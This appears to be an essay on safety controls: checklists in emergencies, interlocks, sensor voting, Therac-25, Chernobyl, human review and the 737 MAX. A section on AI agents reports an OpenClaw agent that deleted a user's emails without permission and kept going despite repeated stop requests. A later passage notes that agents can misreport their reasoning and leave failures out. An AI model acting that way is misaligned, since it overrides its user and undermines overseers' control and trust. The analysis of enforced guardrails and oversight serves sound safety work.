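Airbus wrote the checklist for an engine failure above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude, and did not consider writing one for a failure near the ground. US Airways trained its pilots for the same high-altitude situation. In its simulations, the failure began at 25,000 feet and at least one engine always restarted.

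The third step called for a speed of 300 knots, so that the airflow would turn the engines fast enough to restart, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike. The first part of the checklist also contained three 30-second waits, which together would have taken about half the time left when the first officer began to read. The crew got through nine of the fifteen steps in the first part and none of the second or third parts, according to *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

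The captain took one of the most useful actions of the flight out of checklist order by starting the auxiliary power unit within ten seconds. This kept the electricity on and the flight computers in the mode that protects the aircraft against a stall. Starting the unit was the eleventh step on the checklist, under the heading "when below" 25,000 feet. The aircraft was below that altitude from the beginning, but the steps for restarting the engines came first. The NTSB concluded that a crew who followed the list in order would not have reached this step.

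The crew did miss some guidance that could have helped, because the second part of the checklist gave the best speed for gliding. The captain believed he was flying at that speed, but the aircraft was slower for most of the descent, and in the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a safe margin. The slow approach contributed to the hard landing and fuselage damage. An automatic low-speed warning did not sound because repeated warnings about the ground took priority.

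A separate checklist for landing on water with at least one engine running included a step to switch off those ground warnings. In 2005, after crews reported difficulty jumping between checklists, Airbus copied the water-landing instructions into the engine checklist but left out this step. The crew would not have reached it even if it had been included. Combining checklists makes it harder for a crew to lose their place, but the combined list may be too long to finish.

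The investigators found that the crew chose the most applicable checklist they had. They also judged that the crew would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude (findings republished by the FAA, 2025). This is plausible, although finishing a shorter checklist would not have fixed the engines.

A similar problem arose on Swissair flight 111 in 1998. The crew's smoke checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to complete, but the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after they detected the fire. The Flight Safety Foundation later published a shorter template that prompts crews to consider landing immediately. The NTSB suggested adding exits to other long checklists, such as an instruction to skip to a later step if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet. Such an exit helps only if the designer has foreseen the situation, but it takes seconds to read and may stop a crew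 from working through steps that can't succeed.

### Do checklists help most when time is short?

Checklists seem likely to help most under time pressure, because memory gets worse under stress and people skip checks when they hurry. Arriaga and colleagues' trial supports this idea, but flight 1549 is evidence against the simple version of it. The argument depends on four premises, any of which can fail.

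The crew must have the checklist at hand. On flight 1549, the first officer already had the handbook out when the captain asked for it. He had finished his A320 training about two weeks earlier and recognised at once that this was one of six emergencies that required the handbook instead of the instructions on the cockpit display. Even so, 39 seconds passed before he read the first item, almost a fifth of the flight time remaining after the bird strike. A pilot who hesitated over which source to use could have lost much more time.

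The checklist must also be the right one. People are less likely to choose it under time pressure, which impairs diagnosis. Symptom-based checklists reduce this problem because they depend less on a diagnosis. Even a correct diagnosis isn't always enough. On Flight 1549, both pilots knew within seconds that both engines had failed, but the checklist for that failure did not suit their altitude.

Then reading has to take less time than it saves. Suppose a crew can do a job from memory in five minutes, with a 30% chance of forgetting a step, and needs another four minutes to find and fix the omission. Reading from a list lengthens the job to six minutes but cuts that chance to 10%. With seven minutes available, 70% of crews succeed from memory and 90% succeed with the list. With five and a half minutes, 70% still succeed from memory, but none can finish the list. With more than ten minutes,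 every crew has time to fix an omission and succeeds either way.

On these assumptions, the list is most valuable when the crew has time to read it but not to recover from an error. If they don't have time to read it, they need memory items, a much shorter list or a protective action that doesn't depend on the crew. This boundary moves with practice, because a crew that rehearses with the list will read it faster, and a crew that rarely practises the job will forget more without it.

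The last premise is that crews use the list as its designers intended. It isn't clear how much time pressure affects whether they do. Dismukes and Berman suspect that pilots sometimes recite or merge lists to save time, but they did not find significantly more deviations on flights that were running late. Only 15 of the 60 flights were late, and a late departure puts much less pressure on a crew than an emergency does. Crews' habits may have mattered more, since those who deviated from checklists more often before take-off also tended to do so afterwards.

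Swain and Guttmann gave one set of error estimates for people who use a written procedure correctly and another for how often people misuse it or don't use it. The separation matters because even a good list can't help people who don't use it. If a list cuts the chance of an omission from 5% to 1%, but a quarter of crews don't use it, the overall rate is 2%. Persuading that quarter to use it would lower the rate to 1%, while improving the list until nobody who used it missed a step would lower the rate only to 1.25%.

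## Interlocks: controls that do not wait for a decision

A crew that has no time to read a checklist, or doesn't use the one it has, needs protection that doesn't depend on one. An interlock responds to the state of the system without waiting for anyone's decision. For example, opening the door of a microwave oven cuts the power, whatever the cook intends. People still choose the limit and the response, but designers do so in advance, with weeks to think about them, while an operator might have had two minutes.

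Alarms, checklists and confirmation dialogs can look similar. Suppose a pump is filling a tank that is already at its upper limit.

| Control | What happens | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A horn sounds and the pump keeps running | An operator hearing it, understanding it and stopping the pump |
| Checklist | Nothing, until someone reaches the step "check tank level" | Someone reading that step and looking at the gauge |
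| Confirmation dialog | When the operator presses "fill", the screen asks "Are you sure?" | The operator thinking about the question before answering |
| Interlock | The pump stops | The sensors, the logic and the pump's switch working |

The confirmation dialog is the easiest to mistake for an interlock because it holds the action back. But a click releases the action whatever the level in the tank, so an operator who has clicked "yes" a hundred times can easily start filling a tank that is already full.

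### Permissives, trips and voting

A permissive blocks an action until certain conditions hold. For example, it may keep a pump from starting until a valve is open. An automatic trip forces an action when a measurement passes a limit. Many machines, such as the tank, have both.

Three sensors, A, B and C, measure the level. The trip stops the pump and shuts the inlet valve if at least two of them read 90% or more. In logical terms:

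trip = (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

The permissive lets the pump start only if the level is below 80% and someone has reset the last trip. Suppose sensor C is stuck at 60% and the tank is filling.

1. The level reaches 91%. A and B read 91%, while C still reads 60%.
2. The logic compares each reading with 90%. A and B vote to trip and C does not.
3. Two votes are enough, so the pump stops and the valve shuts.
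4. The level falls to 85%. The pump stays off, because the trip holds until someone resets it.
5. An operator presses reset and tries to start the pump. The permissive blocks the start, because 85% is above 80%.
6. At 78% the operator tries again, and the pump starts.

The trip worked without anyone having to notice the faulty sensor. Voting also protects against a sensor that sticks high and would otherwise cause a needless trip, which costs money and can lead to other problems. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of being stuck low and a 1% chance of being stuck high, independently of the others.

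| Votes needed | Chance of missing a real high level | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2 of 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, a designer has to choose which kind of failure to reduce. A third sensor reduces both kinds and lets a technician take one sensor out for testing while the other two keep protecting the tank.

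Designers sometimes use different rules for different equipment in the same system. Davis-Besse's feedwater protection generally needed two logic channels to agree, one powered by alternating current and the other by direct current. But one channel alone could close the valves that vent steam to the atmosphere, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The figures for voting depend heavily on the sensors failing independently. If one failure in twenty comes from a shared cause, such as a technician miscalibrating all three sensors, the chance of all three sticking low together is 0.05 × 1%, or 0.05%. That alone is larger than the 0.03% in the table. A fourth sensor of the same type would hardly help, but one that works on a different principle might.

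### Dividing the work by time

Designers usually automate a protective action when a crew might not finish it in time. At Davis-Besse, the backup feedwater pumps ran on steam from the same generators they supplied with water, so if they started too late, there might have been no steam to drive them. The automatic system could therefore start them before the water level fell, when pressure at the main pumps' outlet dropped far enough.

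For slower actions, a designer may rely on the operator, but has to show that there is enough time. The US nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets criteria for this, with one period for diagnosis and another for carrying out the action, and more time for work outside the control room. If the plant needs the action sooner than these periods allow, the designer can't rely on the operator in the safety analysis and has to automate the action or change the plant.

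Chemical and oil companies do something similar under IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. An engineer may count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection, typically with a 0.1 probability of failure. The alarm has to be clear, the operator has to know what to do, and there has to be enough time to respond, which many companies set at ten minutes or more. The fault that starts the problem must not also disable the alarm. A response to one alarm among 275 others, as at Milford Haven, should not count as a layer of protection.

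In the earlier example of an overflowing tank, an engineer could probably rely on the operators' response when it took 12 of the 20 minutes available, but not after a second fault had obscured the cause. Automation also relieves the crew of some work when they are busiest. They can check that the automatic actions happened, then turn to slower questions that depend too much on the circumstances to settle in advance, such as where to find enough cooling water for the next day.

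### Multiplying the layers

Engineers can estimate the benefit of each layer by multiplying. Suppose something goes wrong with the tank once in ten years, so that it would overflow without protection. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the interlock fails one time in a hundred. The frequency of overflow is:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

That is once in 10,000 years. If the level rises too fast for the operator to respond, the operator's chance of failure is 1, and the frequency is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 per year. The tank is ten times more likely to overflow, even though the operator's skill and the interlock's reliability haven't changed. To restore the original figure, the owner would need an interlock that fails one time in a thousand, or an alarm early enough for the operator to respond.

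Setting the operator's chance of failure at either 0.1 or 1 is crude, because some crews are fast enough and others aren't, as in the cooling-water example. But under this rule, nobody can justify a slow response by promising to hurry.

The interlock's 0.01 chance of failure depends on regular testing. An interlock rarely has to act, so a fault can stay hidden until someone tests it or it is needed. If technicians test it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average. If hidden faults appear at a rate of 0.02 per year, the chance that the interlock fails when needed is then about 0.02 × ½, or 0.01. If they test it only every five years, that chance rises to about 0.05, and the tank overflows five times as often.

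Multiplying the failure probabilities is also valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the interlock use the same level sensors, and half of the interlock's failures come from those sensors. In those cases the alarm stays silent, so the operator can't respond. The chance that both layers fail is then 0.005 + (0.005 × 0.1), or 0.0055, rather than the 0.001 given by simple multiplication. The tank would overflow about 0.00055 times a year, more than five times the original estimate. Giving the alarm separate sensors would therefore prevent more overflows than halving the operator's errors.

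### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

An interlock can't help if a designer has left it out. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling in late 1982, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found that AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the new machine and relied more on software.

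Errors in the Therac-25's software let several tasks read and change the same stored values at once without proper coordination, so the machine's behaviour could depend on tiny differences in timing. The Therac-20's software contained one of the same errors, but nobody recognised it until after the Therac-25 accidents because the Therac-20's hardware interlocks had prevented injuries. A working interlock can thus hide a fault in the system it protects. Years of safe treatment showed that the software and interlocks were safe together, but showed much less about the safety of the software alone.

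AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 apparently considered only computer failures caused by hardware. It assigned a probability of one in a hundred billion to the computer selecting the wrong energy and gave no justification for the number. With a probability that low, an extra interlock would appear to add nothing.

In November 1985, after the second overdose, a Canadian regulator asked AECL for more hardware interlocks. Four more overdoses followed. AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, in February 1986 and one in Tyler, Texas, in March that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks after its first overdose, the Tyler machine overdosed another patient. AECL added hardware safeguards against software errors after the 1987 recall.

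Leveson and Turner warn against reducing the Therac-25 accidents to a single cause, and fixing the errors one at a time did not make the machine safe. A software check can count as an interlock because it acts without anyone's decision. But if the same program aims the beam and checks the aim, a single error can make both fail. This was still a problem 30 years later, when Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

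### Chernobyl's bypassed protections

On 26 April 1986, a power surge destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a test of a turbine generator. People often cite the accident as a case of operators switching off their own protection. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the IAEA's safety advisory group, operators could disable some safety systems and bypass automatic trips by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals. The operating procedures allowed this in some circumstances.

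But the evidence that these bypasses caused the accident is weak.

| Protection | What the staff did | Effect, in the advisory group's later view |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Blocked it, as the approved test procedure specified, and ran the reactor at half power for about 11 hours | It did not affect how the accident began or developed |
| Trip on shutdown of the turbine generators | Blocked it, in line with the operating and test procedures | The group withdrew its 1986 claim that this trip "would have saved the reactor" |
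| Trip on low water level in the steam separators | Did not reset the level as the rules required | Protection at a lower water level still worked |

The advisory group withdrew its claim about the turbine trip because an earlier trip would have inserted the same control rods, and the emergency shutdown was itself dangerous. Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a graphite section hanging below it. When the rod was fully raised, more than a metre of water lay under the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing section arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. The operators had withdrawn most of the rods, and the group concluded that the shutdown just before the surge "may well have been the decisive contributory factor".

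This interlock was wrongly designed, which is harder for operators to guard against than a bypass. Engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes, but did not make them.

Chernobyl also lacked an interlock that it needed. The written rules required operators to keep a margin equivalent to at least 15 control rods in the core. The protection system did not enforce this minimum, so it depended on operators knowing the current margin and the reason for the limit. A computer about 50 metres from the control console took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin, and it became unreliable during the test. The operators probably did not know the margin's value in the critical minutes, and they thought the limit was meant to help them keep power evenly distributed.

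An automatic trip at 15 rods might not have protected the reactor, because 15 rod equivalents in the wrong positions would still have left it vulnerable. After the accident, engineers raised the margin to between 43 and 45 rods, removed the water columns and made the rods insert faster. They also added a fast-acting shutdown system and more signals to the safety systems, as the IAEA reports.

### When an emergency calls for an override

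Even a well-designed interlock may carry out a wrong command, as the feedwater protection did at Davis-Besse. Another interlock could have prevented both steam generators from being isolated at once, but it would have needed an exception for an accident that broke both steam pipes.

Critics of interlocks can build on that example, because an interlock applies a decision someone made before the event and may block exactly what an unforeseen event requires. The fuses for Davis-Besse's start-up pump had been removed so that nobody could run it with its water supply shut off. This was a sensible precaution until the crew urgently needed the pump. Interlocks could also prevent helpful departures from procedure like those crews have made in simulated emergencies.

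Designers can answer this with an override that nobody can use casually. It might require a key and a second person, sound a reminder while it is active, and record who used it and why. Crews can still improvise, and managers can see from the record whether people are overriding the same interlock every week. If they are, its limit is probably wrong.

This is a good answer for most interlocks, but Chernobyl shows that a deliberate override isn't necessarily a safe one. The staff blocked the emergency cooling with the chief engineer's authorisation, then left it blocked for hours of running that the test did not call for. An override that expires automatically would have forced someone to decide again. A crew with half an hour loses little by following a two-minute override procedure, but the same procedure may be useless to a crew with three minutes. A designer who expects to need a fast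 override should consider whether the interlock has the right limit. For a few protections, the designer may reasonably allow no override, or make the plant shut down if anyone disables them.

### Is an instruction to an AI agent an interlock?

An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools or equipment. Its user may tell it to ask before doing anything. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's AI laboratory, found that such an instruction can give little protection.

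Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and to do nothing until she told it to. She had used the same method on a small practice inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, condensing earlier text to make room for more, and lost her instruction.

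The agent began deleting emails. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed all the processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds. The account is based on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* cautiously records it as an attempt to delete emails.

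Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses the incident to argue that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. It is certainly not an interlock. The model receives the instruction as text, along with the emails and everything else, and the instruction works only if the model still has it and follows it. Chernobyl's 15-rod minimum similarly depended on the operators following it.

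Yue's attempts to stop the agent may have failed for a related reason. PC Gamer (2026) quotes another user who said that the single word "stop" makes OpenClaw abort its task. Yue typed longer messages that contained the word, but never the word alone. If that user was right, the agent had something like an emergency stop, but a person in a panic had to know and type the exact wording. A large button on the phone would have been better.

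Other users have had similar trouble. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, and found that unfollowed instructions contributed to 56. The model ignored an instruction in 38 of these, and compaction had removed one in 28; some reports involved both. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that compaction had removed. These figures come from problems that people chose to report, so they don't show how often agents fail to follow instructions.

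A deny rule that a separate program enforces is much closer to an interlock. The model can only request an action, such as deleting an email, and the program checks the request against the rule before anything happens. If the rule forbids deletion, the program blocks the request whether or not the model's context still contains the instruction not to delete. A sandbox similarly limits which files or network connections the agent's commands can reach. Yan notes that two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, already offer enforced rules and sandboxes.

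OpenClaw also has an enforced gate for commands on the user's computer. *Exec approvals*, a page of the product's documentation, describes it as "a safety interlock". A command runs only if the policy and a list of allowed commands both permit it and, where the settings require it, the user approves. If approval is needed and no one can be reached, the gate blocks the command by default. It also blocks a command that has changed since the user approved it.

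The description is partly right by the definition used here. The list and the default refusal are interlocks because they act without anyone's decision. The approval step relies on a human, so it protects the user only as well as that person judges each request. Yue's screenshots show the agent running its deletions as commands, so an approval step set to ask every time would probably have paused them until she answered. It is unclear whether she had it switched on. Turning off the prompts requires changes to two separate layers of settings, but a single shortcut command makes both changes on the local machine, so the override may be less deliberate than the two layers suggest.

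Incidents in 2026 showed that barriers outside the model can fail too.

Another approach is to make the agent's actions reversible, which gives the user more time to catch a mistake. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent detected the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the agent's goal, but the user could still reject them. This approach would suit a mass deletion of files, but it can't make a leaked password secret again, so that sort of action still needs a barrier that works beforehand.

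## When a human in the loop is a safety control

Designers can't always write a rule that separates an AI system's right actions from its wrong ones, so they often make the system wait for a person's approval. That person is a safety control only to the extent that they make harm less likely. Engineers can estimate how much less likely by asking what has to go right for the person to prevent harm, as they do for an alarm or a relief valve.

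### Five conditions that all have to hold

The argument for relying on a person has five premises:

1. The person sees the facts that matter to the decision.
2. They can tell from those facts whether the action is right.
3. They have time to decide and respond before the harm occurs.
4. They have the authority to refuse, and are willing to use it.
5. What they do actually prevents the harm.

If any one of these premises is false, the person gives no protection. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) drew up a similar list from fieldwork on AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. They found that overseers need to understand the system, see its actions, control its behaviour and have the chance to intervene in time, and that the chance to intervene is of little use without the other three.

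Suppose an AI system proposes a harmful action. The reviewer notices the relevant facts 90% of the time. Having noticed them, the reviewer judges correctly 80% of the time, then acts soon enough 70% of the time, and the action works 95% of the time. If nobody doubts the reviewer's authority, the chance of preventing the harm is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.48

The reviewer stops slightly less than half of the harmful actions, even though each figure is at least 70%. These numbers are illustrative, but they make improvements easy to compare.

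| Change | Chance of preventing the harm |
|---|---|
| As described | 0.48 |
| Reviewer is unwilling to refuse one time in ten | 0.43 |
| Intervention always works | 0.50 |
| Reviewer acts in time 90% of the time | 0.62 |
| All five conditions hold 98% of the time | 0.90 |

The last row is roughly what engineers assume when they count an operator's response to a good alarm as a layer of protection with a 0.1 chance of failure. Each of the five conditions has to hold about 98% of the time to justify that figure.

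Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. If the four rates were measured separately, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.70. It would be 0.35 if every failure fell on a different case, and could be as high as 0.70, the rate of the weakest step, if the reviewer failed on the same difficult cases at every step.

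Reviewers also stop sound actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, and the reviewer stops about half of those and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. The reviewer then stops about five harmful actions and about 20 sound ones. When an agent is tidying a mailbox, a wrong refusal wastes a little time, but wrongly refusing to start emergency cooling could cause an accident.

### Why a second check is worth less than it seems

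A checker often fails for the same reason as the person or system they are checking, which reliability analysts call dependence. If an AI and its reviewer each fail 1% of the time, this kind of dependence makes them fail together more often than the one in 10,000 cases expected from two independent barriers.

THERP, the human reliability method from the earlier discussion of error probabilities, has an equation for each of five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine them into one:

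P(checker fails, given that the first party failed) = *d* + (1 − *d*)*k*

Here *k* is the checker's chance of failing when working alone, and *d* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. One way to read the equation is that the checker repeats the first party's failure with probability *d*, and otherwise performs as they would alone. For a first party and a checker who would each fail 1% of the time alone, the results are:

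| Dependence | *d* | Checker fails after the first party's error | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | 1/2 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

At high dependence, the check only halves the rate of uncaught errors. Even a checker who failed just 0.1% of the time when working alone would still miss about half of the errors, because *d* dominates the equation. A manager in this position should pay to make the check more independent before paying to improve the checker's skill.

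Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and space, serve the same function, or involve people of similar status and training. Analysts unsure between two levels of dependence should choose the higher. They accepted that dependence can also be negative, as when rivals are keen to catch each other's mistakes, but thought this rare in plants where people cooperate. Two operators with the same training who read the same gauge at the same panel within seconds of each other are therefore not independent.

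Yang and Park point out that the weights had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. The 1980 draft of THERP does explain that its creators chose them by looking for answers that seemed believable. They first tried setting low dependence at about 25%, found that it gave results too far from independence, and settled on 5% as an interim value.

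Yang and Park have begun to estimate *d* from data instead of judgement. They used errors by student operators starting up a simulated reactor to measure how often a failure on one action accompanied a failure on an earlier one. For the eight pairs of actions they list, *d* ranged from about 20% to 100%. These values are preliminary and probably too high, because every listed pair had at least one joint failure and six of the eight had exactly one.

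They also assumed that a student would fail only one time in a thousand without dependence, a figure taken from SPAR-H. In the pair with the lowest estimate, five students failed the earlier action and one of them also failed the later one. If students would fail the later action 10% of the time even without dependence, the estimate of *d* falls from 20% to 11%. The data also concern one person doing successive tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about one party checking another. In 2025, the US industry's Electric Power Research Institute released a new method that instead uses credible mechanisms of dependent failure (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026, *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*).

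### When the reviewer sees only the AI's summary

Swain and Guttmann illustrated dependence with a tax return. If a client gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses, the firm can't catch the error, because it relies completely on the client's figures. If the client also prepares a separate return, the firm's arithmetic is independent of the client's. The same two parties can therefore be completely dependent for one kind of error and independent for another.

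A reviewer who sees only an AI system's own summary is in the same position as the firm. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of "temporary files" that holds client records. If the agent has misread the folder's contents, its summary will contain the same misreading, and the reviewer, with nothing to compare it with, depends entirely on the agent's reading. If the summary instead reads "delete the client records to save space", it accurately describes a bad plan, so an attentive reviewer has a good chance of refusing.

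The value of the review then depends on what share of harmful actions come from misreadings that also shape the summary, because the reviewer catches none of those. If that share is 60% and dependence is low for the other 40%, the reviewer catches about 94% of the remaining actions, or 38% of the total. Reading the summaries more carefully could not raise that figure above 40%.

Assuming low dependence is also optimistic for the visible errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research on anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also report that experienced developers tend to expect an agent to follow its plan, although agents can give misleading accounts of their reasoning and leave failures out of their reports. Until someone measures the dependence, it seems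 reasonable to assume that it is complete for facts only the AI has seen and at least moderate for the rest.

Plausible errors are even harder to catch. In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then finds that three instruments in a row seem to need adjusting. They estimated that the technician would adjust all three without becoming suspicious one time in ten if the adjustments were small, and one time in a thousand if they were large. A fluent summary with one wrong detail is more like the case with small adjustments.

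Dependence is lower when the reviewer gets evidence that didn't pass through the AI, such as the list of files or the instrument readings, and gives a judgement before seeing the recommendation. The shift technical advisor similarly checks the plant against separate criteria. Yang and Park's early results are consistent with the value of this separation, since their estimates of *d* were about 26 percentage points lower when two actions used different areas of the interface. A second AI model that reads only the first model's summary would add little.

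### The ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate work partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators then have to watch the system and take over when it fails. Automation makes them worse at both, because their attention fades when little happens on a display and their manual skill fades when they don't use it. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

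Greater reliability makes the problem worse. If a system needs a takeover once in two years, an operator who works one shift in five will face one about every ten years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. She also saw that a person can't check a computer's decisions one by one if they are too fast or too complicated to follow, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

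In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects a person's understanding of a situation. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a form of AI common at the time. Depending on the level of automation, the system gave advice, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or worked alone. When the system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions themselves. They had noticed the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. This loss of understanding was greatest after full automation, and Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to participants watching the system produce an answer instead of working one out themselves.

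A meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and others (2014) found that more automation generally improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. This supports keeping people active, but it may not apply equally to experts. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear simulator and didn't find it. These operators have years of training and much else to keep them involved in the plant, so they may be better protected from the effect than participants who have just learned a task.

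Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's irony now applies to AI agents, because long use of them erodes the skills needed to oversee them. They cite studies of lost skill, reduced vigilance and weaker critical thinking. Theirs is a position paper, and they describe some of the evidence as early, so the paper doesn't establish how fast these skills decline or how fully they return. The argument is most persuasive for people who never had the skill. A developer who approves code in an unfamiliar programming language has no earlier skill to fall back on, and Mitchell and colleagues report that even experts over-rely on AI just outside their own field. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving the work that keeps their knowledge current.

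### Automation bias

Loss of skill takes months or years, but automation can change a person's judgement within a single session. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without adequate checking, either by following its recommendations or by missing events it fails to flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of error in a simulated flying task. Some students had only the gauges, and others also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it caught 59% of the events, while students without it caught 97%. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

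Both groups had the same gauges, so the aid itself made students less likely to notice faults. An analyst who used people's unaided detection rate for the first step of the chain would overestimate the protection a human provides.

People also catch fewer of an automated system's errors when they have other work to do. In an experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), participants flew and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for engine faults. Participants whose routine had constant reliability detected about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the missed faults. Someone who approves an agent's actions between meetings is closer to the group that detected a third.

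Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such studies in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Experiments with two-person crews found roughly as many errors as with one person, as would be expected if the two people's errors were strongly dependent.

Some researchers doubt that "complacency" is the right word for all of this. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an observer can't call an operator complacent without knowing how often the operator should have checked. If a system gives one wrong reading in 10,000, and a busy operator checks one reading in 100, the operator will miss 99% of the wrong ones while making sensible use of their time. The objection is fair, but the designer still has a problem, because the wrong readings get through whether or not the operator is complacent.

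The bias also varies with circumstances. The source of the first information made no difference to the airline pilots in Mosier's later study, and Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer such errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy. Parasuraman and Manzey may therefore be too pessimistic about instructions in general, though accountability is newer to a student who expects a single interview afterwards than to an operator in the tenth year of the job.

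### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show what can happen when a manufacturer relies on a quick human response without testing it in realistic conditions. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added a function called MCAS that automatically moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface of the tail, to bring the nose down. A high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

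On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was faulty and read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the final few movements. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 led to a crash that killed all 157 people on board.

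According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), when Boeing assessed the danger, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement, immediately counter it, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure includes cutting off the stabiliser's electric motor with two switches. These assumptions were consistent with federal guidance. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that regulators assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

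Boeing's simulator tests for the safety assessment produced the stabiliser movement directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause it. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn. The accident crews faced the same signs along with a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each alert pointed to a different problem. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions hadn't adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once, although federal rules already required alerts to be intelligible in those conditions.

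The human backup was not independent of the failure it was meant to handle, because the same faulty sensor that activated MCAS also produced alerts that made MCAS harder to recognise. Boeing had estimated how pilots would respond to the stabiliser movement alone, but it needed to know how they would respond when the sensor fault was also producing those alerts.

The pilots were capable of the right response. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, noticed the repeated trimming, used the cutout switches and completed the flight with manual trim. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the switches, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have turned the trim motor back on, and MCAS acted again. They had found the right switches and had the authority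 to use them, but by the time they did, this no longer solved the problem.

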